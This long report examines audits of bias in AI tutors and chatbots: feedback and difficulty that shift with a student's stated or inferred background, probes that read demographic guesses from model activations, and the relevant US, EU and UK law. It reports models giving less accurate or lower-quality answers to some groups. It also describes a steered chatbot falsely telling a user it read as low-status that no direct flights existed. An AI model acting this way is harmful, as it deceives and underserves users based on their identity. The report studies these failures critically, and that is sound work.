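The instructions in both studies made such judgements very likely. Gupta and colleagues told each model that it was helping to "personalize learning materials" and asked for an explanation "suitable for this student's background and learning level". Weissburg and colleagues asked for an explanation that suited the student's "experience and prior knowledge". Neither prompt included any of the student's work, so the model could follow the instruction only by using the label.

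These studies therefore test a language model's first guess about a student when it is told to make one. Nobody checked whether the size of the adjustments matched any real difference between students, and the wide disagreement between models suggests that it did not. If GPT-4o writes simpler explanations for disabled students and GPT-OSS writes more complex ones, at least one of those adjustments doesn't fit what the students know. People who would let a tutor use background at the start could reply that the models did roughly what Phelps's formula recommends when a student hasn't answered any questions yet, but these problems weaken that defence.

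The prompts are plausible. A teacher might well ask a chatbot to explain fractions to a class of low-income students, and a company that advertises personalised lessons may put something similar in its standing instructions. But a tutor also has the student's work during a lesson, and the remaining audits come closer to that situation.

### Comments on the same essay

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Llama) to write comments that would help eighth-graders revise 600 real essays. Half the essays were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform. The models received each essay once with no description of its author and then again, unchanged, with descriptions such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student has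 a learning disability designation."

Tan and colleagues compared thousands of comments by looking for words that were much more common with one description of the student than with another, and kept the 20 most distinctive words for each. Comments to students described as Black contained more words like "great", "powerful" and "experience", and fewer like "evidence", "claim" and "unclear". For English learners, "spelling", "verb" and "tense" became more common, while "argument" and "counterargument" became rarer. Comments to students described as having a learning disability used "easier", "shorter" and "let's" more often. The model more often wrote that it loved or appreciated something when the student was described as female, and more often suggested adding evidence when the student was described as male.

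The table shows how much of the feedback consisted of each description's 20 words, after removing very common words and those specific to the essay topics.

| Description | Share of its 20 words when the prompt had no description | Share when the prompt included it |
|---|---|---|
| English learner | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% |
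| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% |

These increases are somewhat inflated, because Tan and colleagues chose the words from the same feedback in which they measured them. Words chosen for being common in one set of comments will look common there partly by luck. It would be fairer to choose the words from feedback on half of the essays and count them in feedback on the other half. Still, luck cannot explain the whole pattern, because most of the words appeared for more than one model, and many recurred when Tan and colleagues analysed the two essay topics separately.

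The study concludes that several groups got more praise and less substantive criticism, much as Harber found with human readers. The words and sample comments reasonably support this conclusion, but it does not rest on a count of criticisms. "Give a second example", for instance, is a substantive criticism that contains none of the usual vocabulary of evidence and claims. Showing directly that the model withheld feedback would require listing the faults in each essay and checking which ones it mentioned under each description of the student.

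The attention to grammar in English learners' essays is easier to judge. The essay contained the same spelling mistakes when the prompt did not mention who wrote it. If those mistakes deserved comment, every writer should have heard about them, even though a teacher might welcome the attention to grammar for students who are still learning English. If the mistakes mattered less than the essay's argument, the English learner missed the more useful advice.

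The wording of the prompt also contributed, because it asked for feedback that would best address the student's needs. Yet the models were given the whole essay, and the description of the student still had a large influence, often about ten times that of the essay's quality or the real author's characteristics on Tan and colleagues' measure. Even calling a student White slightly increased the share of words typical of comments to Black students, from 1.0% to 1.4%, so mentioning any race seems to prompt some talk about identity.

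A description of past attainment had a similar effect. The models wrote short corrections of spelling and grammar when told that a student "does not meet academic standards", but suggested ways to develop the argument when told that the student who wrote the same essay exceeded the standards. This report does not count past attainment as background, and a tutor that judges only the student's work could reasonably keep a record of it. But the result shows that an old record can distort how a model assesses new work, so removing race and income from the prompt would not be enough.

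When Tan and colleagues replaced the descriptions with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, some of the same words became more common, but the effects were much weaker and less consistent. A model that receives only a student's name may therefore give much fairer feedback than one that receives the student's full school record.

The researchers, writing for The Learning Agency, an American education organisation, point out that good teachers also adapt to the person. A teacher who knows a student may begin with encouragement or focus on grammar that week. But the models applied the same adjustments to everyone who shared a label.

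### Help during a conversation

In EduFair-Bench, Zhao and colleagues had five language models tutor a simulated student in conversations of up to ten turns about maths, physics and chemistry questions. Another language model played the student, who was struggling and unmotivated. The tutors were GPT-5-mini, a large model from DeepSeek and three much smaller models. Each tutor's prompt stated one fact about the student, such as "Grade 9 female student taking a math class", but did not ask the tutor to adapt to it. The model playing the student did not receive this description.

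Another model then judged whether the tutor, in each turn, recognised the student's mistake, gave away the answer, broke the problem into steps, left the student something to work out, and softened the correction. Its judgements agreed well with those of three human judges on 180 turns. These measures are far more informative about challenge and support than a reading grade is, because a tutor that gives away the answer makes the task easier, however long its sentences are.

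For each question, Zhao and colleagues compared the tutor's behaviour towards two students who differed only in the description. They ranked the differences by size and calculated

r = (W₊ − W₋) / (W₊ + W₋),

where W₊ is the sum of the ranks of the differences in one direction and W₋ the sum of those in the other. If the tutor favours neither student, r is close to 0, and if it always favours the same one, r is 1 or −1. When all the differences are the same size, an r of 0.10 means that 55 of every 100 go one way and 45 the other. Zhao and colleagues treat anything from 0.10 upwards as large enough to matter.

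First language and immigration produced the biggest gaps, mainly in physics. Across the five measures, DeepSeek's model averaged 0.28 for first language and 0.22 for immigration, and GPT-5-mini averaged 0.21 for first language. Gaps for sex and family income were generally smaller. In maths, a description of the student mostly affected whether the tutor broke the problem into steps and left the student something to do. In the sciences, it had more effect on how gently the tutor corrected mistakes. More capable tutors were not reliably fairer. The weakest of the five, a small Llama model, reached the threshold in only one of twelve combinations of subject and kind of background.

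These figures have a serious gap because Zhao and colleagues averaged the sizes of the effects without their signs. The 0.28 could mean that DeepSeek's model gave students with another first language more steps and gentler corrections, which some of them might need. It could equally mean that the model gave them less help than other students.

Dropping the signs also means that an average can never be zero, even for a perfectly fair tutor. With n pairs of conversations, no ties and no real bias, r varies around zero with a standard deviation of

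√(2(2n + 1) / (3n(n + 1))),

and its average size is about 0.8 times that. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on only 150 questions in each science, to save money. The formula then gives a standard deviation of 0.094 and an average size of 0.075, which is three-quarters of the way to the threshold before the tutor has done anything unfair. For the other tutors, which answered up to 500 questions in each science and 907 in maths, the chance averages are about 0.04 and 0.03.

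Ties make this worse. If GPT-5-mini treated both students identically on 100 of the 150 questions, only the other 50 would count, and chance alone would produce an average gap above 0.11. Ties are likely because a tutor that softens every correction will do so for both students. Counting how often a tutor's gap crosses 0.10 therefore reveals little about how fair it is. Gaps of 0.2 or more are harder to attribute to chance, especially DeepSeek's 0.28, but they are probably somewhat exaggerated because they are the largest of 60 results.

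### Names and wrong guesses in conversation

Zhao and colleagues also ran the conversations with only a name in the tutor's prompt: Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon. The average gap was 0.14 in physics and about 0.07 in both maths and chemistry, where it could be mostly noise if many pairs tied. GPT-5-mini reacted less to names than to stated facts, as did the models in Tan and colleagues' study. The small Llama model hardly reacted when the prompt stated the student's background, but its gap reached 0.21 with names.

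That is hard to interpret because each group had a single name. A difference between Michael and Wei may come from those two names rather than from how a model treats Western and Asian boys in general. Using dozens of names for each group would separate the two explanations.

In another version, Zhao and colleagues told the simulated student that it was male or female, and gave the tutor either the same description or the opposite one. This imitates a tutor that has guessed wrong, though only about sex. Gaps were larger when the description was wrong than when it was right in 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject. The largest rise was in a small Qwen model's maths lessons, from 0.07 to 0.24. Zhao and colleagues conclude that contradictory information amplifies unequal treatment.

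But the same result could appear even if wrong guesses did no special harm. Suppose the tutor breaks problems into more steps when its prompt describes the student as female, the simulated student needs fewer steps when its own prompt describes it as female, and each effect is 0.1. When the prompts agree, the effects cancel, and the conversations with female and male students look alike. When they disagree, the effects add up to a gap of 0.2. So the larger gaps may show only that the tutor and the simulated student react to gender in opposite ways. Real students do not change how they do physics because of a line in a prompt, so this part of the experiment provides little evidence about what a wrong guess would do to them.

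### When the model also has the student's record

If a description matters less once a model has solid evidence about a student, a tutor could reduce the problem by collecting that evidence. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) tested that premise in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, though in school counselling rather than tutoring. They wrote 900 short cases about American students and asked six models questions such as whether a student belonged in remedial or advanced classes, to be answered on a four-point scale. Each case appeared with 14 descriptions of the student's background and also with the words "a student" alone, for a total of 243,000 answers.

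Some cases included only the description. Others added vague remarks, such as that the student was hardworking or sometimes disengaged, and others included figures, such as a grade average of 2.8 and 88% attendance.

When the models had only a description of the student, family income strongly affected their judgments. Asked to judge a student's path after graduation, they rated low-income students 0.59 points lower than someone described as "a student" and affluent students 0.39 points higher. The gap between the two groups is almost a full point on a scale whose top and bottom are three points apart. The models were also more likely to recommend affluent students for advanced classes, which is the decision most like a tutor's choice of difficulty.

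Giving the model concrete figures removed most of this bias. Across all groups, the average size of the bias was 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with figures. For descriptions of income and class, it fell from 0.31 when the model had no other information to 0.08 when it also had average grades and attendance. Some of the remaining bias may be noise, since these averages also ignore whether each difference was positive or negative. This is the pattern Phelps's formula would produce as w rises. It also resembles the results of the experiments in which human teachers ignored false information about students they already knew.

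Not every model improved. When given neutral figures, DeepSeek Reasoner still rated the described students 0.29 points higher on average than "a student". A learner model must give less weight to background as evidence accumulates, and Adamczyk and colleagues found no guarantee that a language model does this.

When a case criticised the student vaguely, as inconsistent or uncertain about the future, without giving figures, the models rated nearly every described group higher than "a student". They rated Black boys, for instance, 0.56 points higher on whether they were gifted. Adamczyk and colleagues leave the cause open. In counselling, the extra half point might give a student an opportunity, but a tutor that similarly gave too little weight to signs of difficulty in certain students could delay the help they need.

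The six models also differed widely. GPT-5.2 showed the least bias, with a significant average effect for only one of the 14 groups (working-class students). Grok 4.1 Fast, another recent model, had the steepest gradient from low-income to affluent students. These averages can hide bias, because a model that overrates a group in one situation and underrates it in another will look fair overall. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, for example, underrated low-income students by only 0.03 points on average across all situations and levels of detail. Even so, the contrast between GPT-5.2 and Grok shows that a school's choice of model can matter and that newer models are not necessarily fairer.

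### From audits to classrooms

Most of this research tests general-purpose models with a short prompt, whereas a school buys a finished product whose developer has added instructions, course material and perhaps a learner model. Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues (2025) examined an existing tutor running on different language models in *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models*. Zhao and colleagues cite that work as documenting bias in a commercial tutor, though not in teaching strategies such as when to give away an answer. Comparing models is useful because a company can replace the one behind its tutor overnight, and an audit of the old version may not apply to the new one.

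Unequal treatment can also take forms that a study of tone or reading level would miss. MIT's *Study*, a university news article, reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 sometimes gave less accurate answers to users with weaker English or less formal education, and a wrong explanation does more damage than a simple one. *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, from the tutoring organisation UPchieve, describes the risk that a model estimating what students know may react to the way they write, as human raters sometimes do. A tutor with that fault could set easier problems for a student whose maths was fine, even if its replies were accurate and polite.

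The models in these audits are also old by late-2026 standards. Several date from 2024, and even GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast are no longer among the most capable, so the exact effect sizes are a poor guide to what a tutor would do today. The wide differences between models of the same age are more likely to have lasted, because they seem to depend on how each company trains its models.

None of the five audits reported in detail here involved real students, so they cannot show whether anyone learned less. The studies of teachers' expectations suggest that persistently easier work would hold students back, but a slightly simpler sentence might make no difference. EduFair-Bench had the longest conversations, at ten turns, and each was about a single question, so the audits also cannot show whether a line about family income would still affect a tutor's choices after fifty problems. To find out,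 a researcher could give a tutor the same fifty answers under two descriptions of the student and compare the fifty-first problems it sets.

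## Guessing background from names, writing and other signs

A school worried by these audits could delete the line about family income from the tutor's prompt. This may change little if the tutor can still infer income from the student's name, school, device, postcode and everything the student types.

### How proxies bring back a deleted trait

Proxy discrimination means treating people differently because of information that matters only because it is correlated with a background trait. It can happen without anyone intending it, since a program that learns from past students' results will use whatever predicts them, including facts that stand in for a trait its designers left out.

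Suppose half of a tutor's students come from low-income families and have an average ability of −0.25, while the others average 0.25. The tutor has no data on income, but it has data on whether each student attends a high-poverty school, uses a shared phone instead of a laptop, and lives in a poor postcode. Each sign applies to 80% of low-income students and 20% of the others. Within each group, the signs are unrelated to each other and to ability. The tutor starts each new student at the average ability of past students with the same number of signs.

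| Signs of low income | Share of these students who are low-income | Starting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | −0.24 |
| 2 | 80% | −0.15 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.15 |
| 0 | 2% | 0.24 |

A tutor using the three signs starts low-income students 0.33 below the others on average, which is two-thirds of the 0.50 gap it would produce if given their incomes. Five such signs would reproduce about four-fifths of that gap. Using signs instead of incomes also creates new mistakes, because about one in ten better-off students has two or three signs and starts at −0.15 or lower.

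In this example, postcode is purely a stand-in for income, because it predicts nothing among students whose families earn the same. Reading level is a mediating variable, like the absences in Baker and colleagues' example, because it affects how a student copes with a wordy problem whatever the family earns. A tutor that uses plainer wording for weak readers may do so more often for low-income students, but the reason for the plainer wording applies to each student who gets it.

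The same information can be relevant to one decision and a proxy in another. A student's low reading level is a good reason for a tutor to shorten its sentences, but poor evidence about whether the student can expand a bracket. If a student uses a shared phone, the tutor may have reason to show a smaller diagram, but not to set an easier equation.

### Guesses from essays

A language model may be able to guess a student's background from their writing, without data such as a postcode. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave GPT-4o about 5,600 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. They asked it to guess each writer's sex and whether English was their first language, and allowed it to answer "uncertain". When it guessed, it identified sex correctly 86% to 96% of the time, depending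 on the essay topic, and first language 75% to 87% of the time.

The result for sex is impressive, since boys and girls wrote similar numbers of essays, but it covers only the essays for which the model made a guess. The result for first language is weaker than it looks, because native speakers wrote between 75% and 97% of the essays on each topic. Always guessing "native" would have worked about as well or better.

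GPT-4o also scored the essays in separate sessions. On some topics, its scores for non-native speakers were further from the human scores when it had correctly identified the writers as non-native. This does not show that the guess caused the larger gap, because the model did not have its guess when it scored the essay. An essay with many second-language mistakes may be both easier to identify as non-native and harder to score.

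Yang and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Kwako and Ormerod (2024), which trained a language model to score essays and found traces of demographic differences in the model's internal layers. A scoring model can therefore contain information about students' demographics even if nobody asks it to guess them.

### Guesses inside the model

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, showed how to read such information while a chatbot is running. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, the open model they studied, each list has 5,120 numbers. They fitted a formula called a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score s. Then

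chance that the user has the trait = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The probes were very accurate on invented conversations. With 19 real users, they were right about age, sex and education 78% of the time on average after six turns. But all 19 had degrees, and nearly all were probably adults under 65, so always guessing "adult woman with a degree" would have been right about 86% of the time. Over whole conversations, the probes were less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%).

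The stronger finding is that these internal numbers affect what the chatbot writes. Chen and colleagues changed them by adding a fixed list of numbers v, multiplied by a strength N:

new activations = old activations + N × v.

When researchers shifted a chatbot's activations towards those for a user of low socioeconomic status, it stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and claimed that none existed. When one participant made the same change, the chatbot shortened his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days.

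Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether stereotypes can trigger these guesses. They wrote conversations in which a user asks for advice and mentions food, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with one group, such as miso soup with Asian people. For Gemma, a small open model, a probe classified the user as Asian after 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content and 7.4% of neutral ones. For a small Llama model, the shares were 24.6% and zero.

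Yet when the user asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers. When the user asked for a story about a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. A developer therefore can't find out whether a tutor makes such guesses just by asking it. Students can't always prevent wrong guesses by stating the truth, either. Even when users had given their gender at the start, the probes showed Llama assigning them a different one in up to 38.6% of conversations.

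### Real conversations and newer models

Real conversations rarely contain so many stereotypes. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used real conversations and found that guessing was much less successful. They asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to guess the backgrounds of the people in about 7,500 chats. Kimi did better than always choosing the most common answer only for gender (58.6 against 49.8 on a 100-point scale) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). On education it scored 33.0, against 59.7 for the most common answer.

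They also added questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics to the end of real chats, and had three smaller models answer them. Even the groups whose answers differed most got different answers to at most 2.5 of 50 yes-or-no questions on average. The topic of the earlier chat mattered much more. Models recommended higher salaries after a chat about luxury travel and lower ones after a chat about looking for a job.

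Younger people talk about job searches more often, so the topic can act as a proxy for age even if the model never infers anyone's age. But topic explains only a small part of the differences between groups. When Neplenbroek and colleagues took it into account, the measured influence of background typically fell by about 14%.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared several signs of race in requests for health, salary and legal advice. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 inferred this 99.3% of the time. For prompts with typically Black names, the rate was only 9% to 36%, depending on the list of names. It was 10% for prompts in African American English and under 2% for prompts that followed a Black user's earlier conversation.

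A model can respond to dialect without guessing the user's race. OLMo 2, a small open model, never inferred from African American English that a user was Black. But its answers to prompts in the dialect differed from those in standard English by 4% to 8%, with the dialect ahead on two subjects and behind on the third. The reading level of a prompt also predicted the answers of all three models on all three subjects. Stopping a tutor from guessing race would therefore not ensure that it treats different ways of writing alike.

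### Guesses that stay in memory

Long-term memory can turn a brief mistake into a lasting one. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested how models build up profiles of users, using a memory with a section for demographics. It instructed the model to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, which imitates commercial systems' tendency to keep what they have stored.

Suppose a tutor wrongly records that a student comes from a low-income family. Solving equations correctly won't expose the mistake, because her answers don't show what her parents earn. They could expose a wrong entry about her algebra, such as "cannot expand brackets", the next time she expanded them correctly.

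Better memory software may not solve this on its own. *DynamicMem* (2026) tested five memory systems on the records of invented users over 15 simulated months. None could both retain the facts that stayed true and replace those that changed, because the methods that protected old facts also tended to block corrections. Developers can reduce the risk by storing what the student did, such as "dropped the factor when expanding", rather than guesses about who the student is.

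### Dialect in maths answers

A model's sensitivity to dialect need not affect the maths marks it gives. *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems* (Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 394 answers from an American learning platform. All the answers contained a feature of African American English, and most came from schools in the South. The researchers copied each answer and changed that feature to standard English, for example replacing "He done more than Andre" with "He did more than Andre". GPT-4o scored both versions from 0 to 4.

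The original answers scored 0.02 points lower on average, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.713). The margin of error runs from 0.13 points lower to 0.09 higher, so a large penalty is unlikely, but the test could have missed a small one. That margin is about as wide as it would be if the two sets of answers had come from different students, although comparing each answer with its own copy should have narrowed it.

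The change in wording was also small. Most of the standardised copies still contained other nonstandard grammar or spelling mistakes. Siedahmed and colleagues also had only school-level data, so they could not confirm which students spoke the dialect. The result is reassuring about a single "done" or double negative, but it does not show how GPT-4o would treat a student who writes in the dialect throughout.

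### Removing and rewriting information

The easiest remedy is to stop sending the tutor facts it does not need. The prompt printed in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), which describes a trial in British classrooms, gave the model each student's first name and, where available, an ability level. Zhao and colleagues found that names alone can change how a tutor behaves. To keep names from the model, a developer can have it write a placeholder that other software replaces with the student's name, so the student still gets a personal greeting.

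Removing other fields helps only if few proxies remain. In the worked example, if the device and postcode were removed but the school was kept, the tutor would still start low-income students 0.18 below the others, down from 0.33. Removing all three would close the gap in starting estimates, but the tutor would have less information about each new student. Deleting an "English learner" label may also remove the only sign that a student needs simpler English. As with dyslexia, a setting such as "use short sentences" would preserve the support without the label.

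Removing fields leaves the student's messages unchanged. A developer could have a second program rewrite each message in neutral, standard English before the tutor reads it. This would hide both the dialect and anything a model might infer from it, which would address the problem seen in OLMo 2. But it would also hide evidence that a student is struggling with English, and in a writing lesson it would remove the mistakes the student wants to fix.

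Rewriting a student's words in standard English can also change their mathematical meaning. One student in Siedahmed and colleagues' data wrote that "no one can't pay no more than 12$ dollars". In African American English, several negatives can reinforce each other, so the student most likely meant that nobody can pay more than $12. The standardised copy says the opposite: "any one can pay more than 12$". A trained member of the research team made that change by hand, and an automatic rewriter could make the same kind of mistake without anyone noticing.

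A safer option is possible in algebra, where students write 6x + 4 the same way whatever their dialect. One part of the tutor could choose problems using only the student's equations, while another uses the full message to write the reply. This would not work when the task is to explain an answer in words.

### Instructions and changes inside the model

A developer can also tell the model to ignore background. Siedahmed and colleagues tried a second prompt that listed the dialect features and told GPT-4o not to mark students down for them. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.26 for the standardised copies. But the second prompt also asked only for complete and correct work, while the first required a complete explanation for full marks. This looser rule may account for much of the increase, so the result is weak evidence that the dialect instruction worked.

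Neplenbroek and colleagues tried a similar instruction, telling models not to base advice on any characteristics of the user, but it helped only with political questions. A model that strictly obeyed such an instruction might also ignore a student's need for simpler English.

Changing the activations is more direct, but it works better for correcting a guess than for preventing one. In 2025 experiments, Neplenbroek and colleagues could usually move a model towards the identity the user had stated. When they tried to move it towards "no information", its answers to indirect questions generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. When they changed the activations too much, the replies got worse until they contained only the name of the user's group. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't change the model's activations.

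Further training may help without these side effects. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) found that stored information about users changed how well models reasoned about emotions, and that the effect differed between demographic groups. Training on pairs of better and worse replies reduced this bias while preserving the models' general abilities. The training examples distinguished tasks that should depend on the user from those that should not. A developer could use the same approach to teach a tutor to adjust its wording without changing the equation, but the experiment did not test teaching.

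### Asking the student

A student's stated need is better evidence than a guess. Chen and colleagues gave 19 participants a dashboard that showed the chatbot's estimates of their age, sex, education and social class and let them change these. They strongly wanted to see the estimates (6.1 out of 7) and to control them (6.0). But several found the display uncomfortable, and one pointed out that a poor user might not enjoy having to select "low" socioeconomic status. A woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male was sad that the best setting did not match who she was.

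A school should therefore be wary of giving students a list of labels to correct. The tutor can instead ask "Would you like shorter sentences?" rather than "Is English your first language?" This gets the information it needs without the "English learner" label, which made models focus more on grammar in Tan and colleagues' study.

Some students will choose badly, so the tutor can also compare how students do on formally and plainly worded versions of similar problems. A student who can set up the taxi equation only from the plain version needs help with formal wording, whatever language the family speaks at home.

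## What the law and developers' own rules allow

A tutor that asks students whether they want shorter sentences carries less legal risk than one that guesses their first language and acts on the guess. American, European and British law all restrict how a school may treat a student because of race, sex or disability. They differ on whether the different treatment has to be intentional, and all of them give little protection to a student recorded as low-income.

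### Different treatment in American law

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to programmes that receive federal money, including public schools and nearly all colleges. It forbids discrimination "on the ground of race, color, or national origin" (quoted in New Jersey School Boards Association, *U.S. Department of Education Rescinds Title VI Regulations*). Title IX, passed in 1972, similarly forbids sex discrimination, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act cover disability. A school still has these duties when it buys its teaching from a software company.

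A policy can be intentional discrimination even if it involves no ill will and relies on accurate averages. In the 1970s, Los Angeles's water and power department made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held this illegal in Manhart (1978). The statistics were right, but many women do not outlive the average man. Manhart concerned employment rather than schools, but starting a girl's algebra estimate at the average for girls relies on the same reasoning as the pension fund's.

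Courts are even stricter about race. A public school that treats students differently by race needs a compelling reason and must show that it could not reach its aim without using race. A tutor can nearly always set another problem instead of using race. In the earlier worked example, knowing a student's group cut the typical error by only about 1.5% after four answers, and a court seems very unlikely to accept so small a gain as a reason.

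Title IX's regulations let schools group students by ability in physical education if they measure individual performance by objective standards that take no account of sex. This is a useful model for AI tutors because it is very close to judging only the student's work.

The federal civil rights laws do not mention income, and the Supreme Court declined in 1973 to treat poverty as it treats race. If a tutor gives the low-income ninth-grader an easier equation, the school has probably broken none of these laws, unless the school uses income as a cover for race. Yet income had the most consistent effect on the models that Gupta and colleagues audited.

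### The end of federal action on unequal effects

A rule can hurt one group more than another without mentioning any group, which American lawyers call disparate impact. For example, if a tutor gives easier equations whenever a student pauses for forty seconds, students who translate the problem in their heads will pause that long more often and get easier equations than their algebra skills warrant.

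Until recently, the Education Department could act against a school over such effects. Students could not sue over them because, as Education Week reports, the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that Title VI gave private citizens no right to do so. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability in general. That December, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) removed this liability from that department's rules. The U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) did the same for schools from July 24, 2026. K-12 Dive reports that the department did not ask for public comment first.

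The U.S. Department of Education argued in its announcement that the old rules let demographic data alone prove a violation and so pushed schools to take race into account. An AI tutor could raise that problem, since a company afraid of unequal results might quietly adjust the difficulty by race. Sixty organisations objected in the National Center for Youth Law's *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026) that the change allows policies that disproportionately harm students by race. Their concern applies to language models, because a model can treat students unequally without anyone at the school or the company intending it.

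National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025) confirms that intentional discrimination remains unlawful despite the change, and JD Supra's *The Department of Justice’s Final Rule Eliminates Liability for Disparate Impact Discrimination* notes that schools may still face claims under state law. A paired test provides better evidence than a gap in results because it can show that race itself caused the difference. It is unsettled whether this amounts to intent when a language model made the choice, but a school that knows of the result and keeps using the tutor will find it harder to claim it didn't know.

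### Support that requires knowing about a student

Treating everyone identically can also break the law. In the early 1970s, San Francisco taught many Chinese-speaking students in English without helping them learn it. The Supreme Court held in Lau v. Nichols (1974) that giving them the same books and teachers as everyone else was not equal treatment. That decision relied on a federal rule against discriminatory effects, so it is weaker support now. But the Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974 also requires schools to take "appropriate action" to overcome language barriers, and students can sue under it.

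Schools usually ask families what language they speak at home, use the answer to decide whose English to test, and rely on the test to decide who needs help. A tutor could likewise use a student's background to decide what to test, and rely on the result to decide whether the student needs help.

American law requires a written plan tailored to each student whose disability calls for special education. In 2017 the Supreme Court considered the case of Endrew, an autistic boy whose school had set him largely the same goals year after year. The Court ruled that barely more than trivial progress is not enough, and said that every child should have the chance to meet challenging objectives. An AI tutor that sets easier work just because it reads "autism" in a prompt does nearly the opposite. The school must know about the disability to write the plan, but the tutor may need only the plan's instructions.

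### The European Union

The EU's AI Act does not forbid a tutor to use background. It sorts AI systems by risk and imposes duties such as documentation, human oversight and checks for bias on those it classes as high-risk. The current text, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces, lists four educational uses:

- deciding admission, or assigning students to institutions
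- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education a student should receive or can enter
- watching for cheating during tests

The EU AI Act classes AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". On a plain reading, this covers an adaptive tutor that marks one equation and uses the result to pick the next. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) read the clause more narrowly, treating assessment as high-risk if it counts towards a grade but not if it only guides learning. Under the draft, systems that adjust difficulty "based on a student's performance" are therefore not high-risk. Nor is a learning companion that gives a dyslexic student larger text or reads aloud, provided nobody uses it for grading.

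A tutor can easily become high-risk, though. The European Commission counts a learning assistant as high-risk if teachers use its end-of-unit reports to help decide grades. It also counts tools that place students in beginner, intermediate or advanced classes, including those that do so by determining the most suitable module for a student to take next. Moving a student from fifth-grade fractions to an algebra course may therefore be high-risk, while choosing the next equation is not. The distinction makes sense for a single equation, but a tutor that assigns hundreds of easy ones can keep a student out of algebra as effectively as a placement decision.

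The draft also leaves open what happens if a tutor sets difficulty by family income as well as performance. The Act's rule on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person from personal data) does not settle this, because it covers only systems that already serve one of the listed purposes. Those systems lose an exemption for low-risk systems if they profile people.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July moved the start of these high-risk duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, which gives schools and companies time to prepare. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission plans to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026. The guide says these guidelines are not law, but the authorities enforcing the Act will use them as a starting point.

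The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists bans already in force on emotion recognition in schools and on using biometric data, such as faces, to deduce certain protected traits. A tutor therefore may not infer a student's race from webcam images, but the Act has no similar ban on inferring it from the dialect they type in.

Older European law does more to restrict how a tutor chooses the next equation. The EU's race equality directive of 2000 covers education and forbids both different treatment and unjustified unequal effects, so Europe keeps the protection that the US government has just dropped. Data protection law also makes race and health "special" data that an organisation needs a specific legal ground to process. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) now provides such a ground for detecting and correcting bias, in exceptional cases and where strictly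 necessary, even for systems that are not high-risk. That makes it easier to let an auditor hold the background data without giving it to the tutor, as Baker and colleagues recommend.

### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain the Equality Act 2010 bans both different treatment and unjustified unequal effects, and requires schools to make reasonable adjustments for disabled students. It also covers mistaken beliefs about who somebody is, so a school that treats a student worse because it wrongly thinks he is Pakistani has still discriminated by race.

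The Department for Education's product standards for generative AI, which it expanded in January 2026, are guidance rather than law. Under the standards, developers should test products with a diverse range of users. Products should offer hints before full answers and avoid doing the thinking for students. A tutor that gives answers sooner to some groups than to others would do badly against these standards.

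The same month, the government announced AI tutoring tools that could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year, and aimed to make them available to schools by the end of 2027. The plan uses background to decide who most needs extra teaching. That is easier to defend than using background to decide how hard the teaching should be, because a pupil can get the extra hours and still work towards the same exam. But the tutor's developers will know that many of its users are poor, and they could build low expectations into the standing instructions it follows with every pupil.

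### What developers tell their models

AI companies also publish rules for their own models. These can cover what the law leaves out, such as income, but a student can't enforce them, and a model may not follow them. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. In October 2026 it announced, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that it had reorganised them around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

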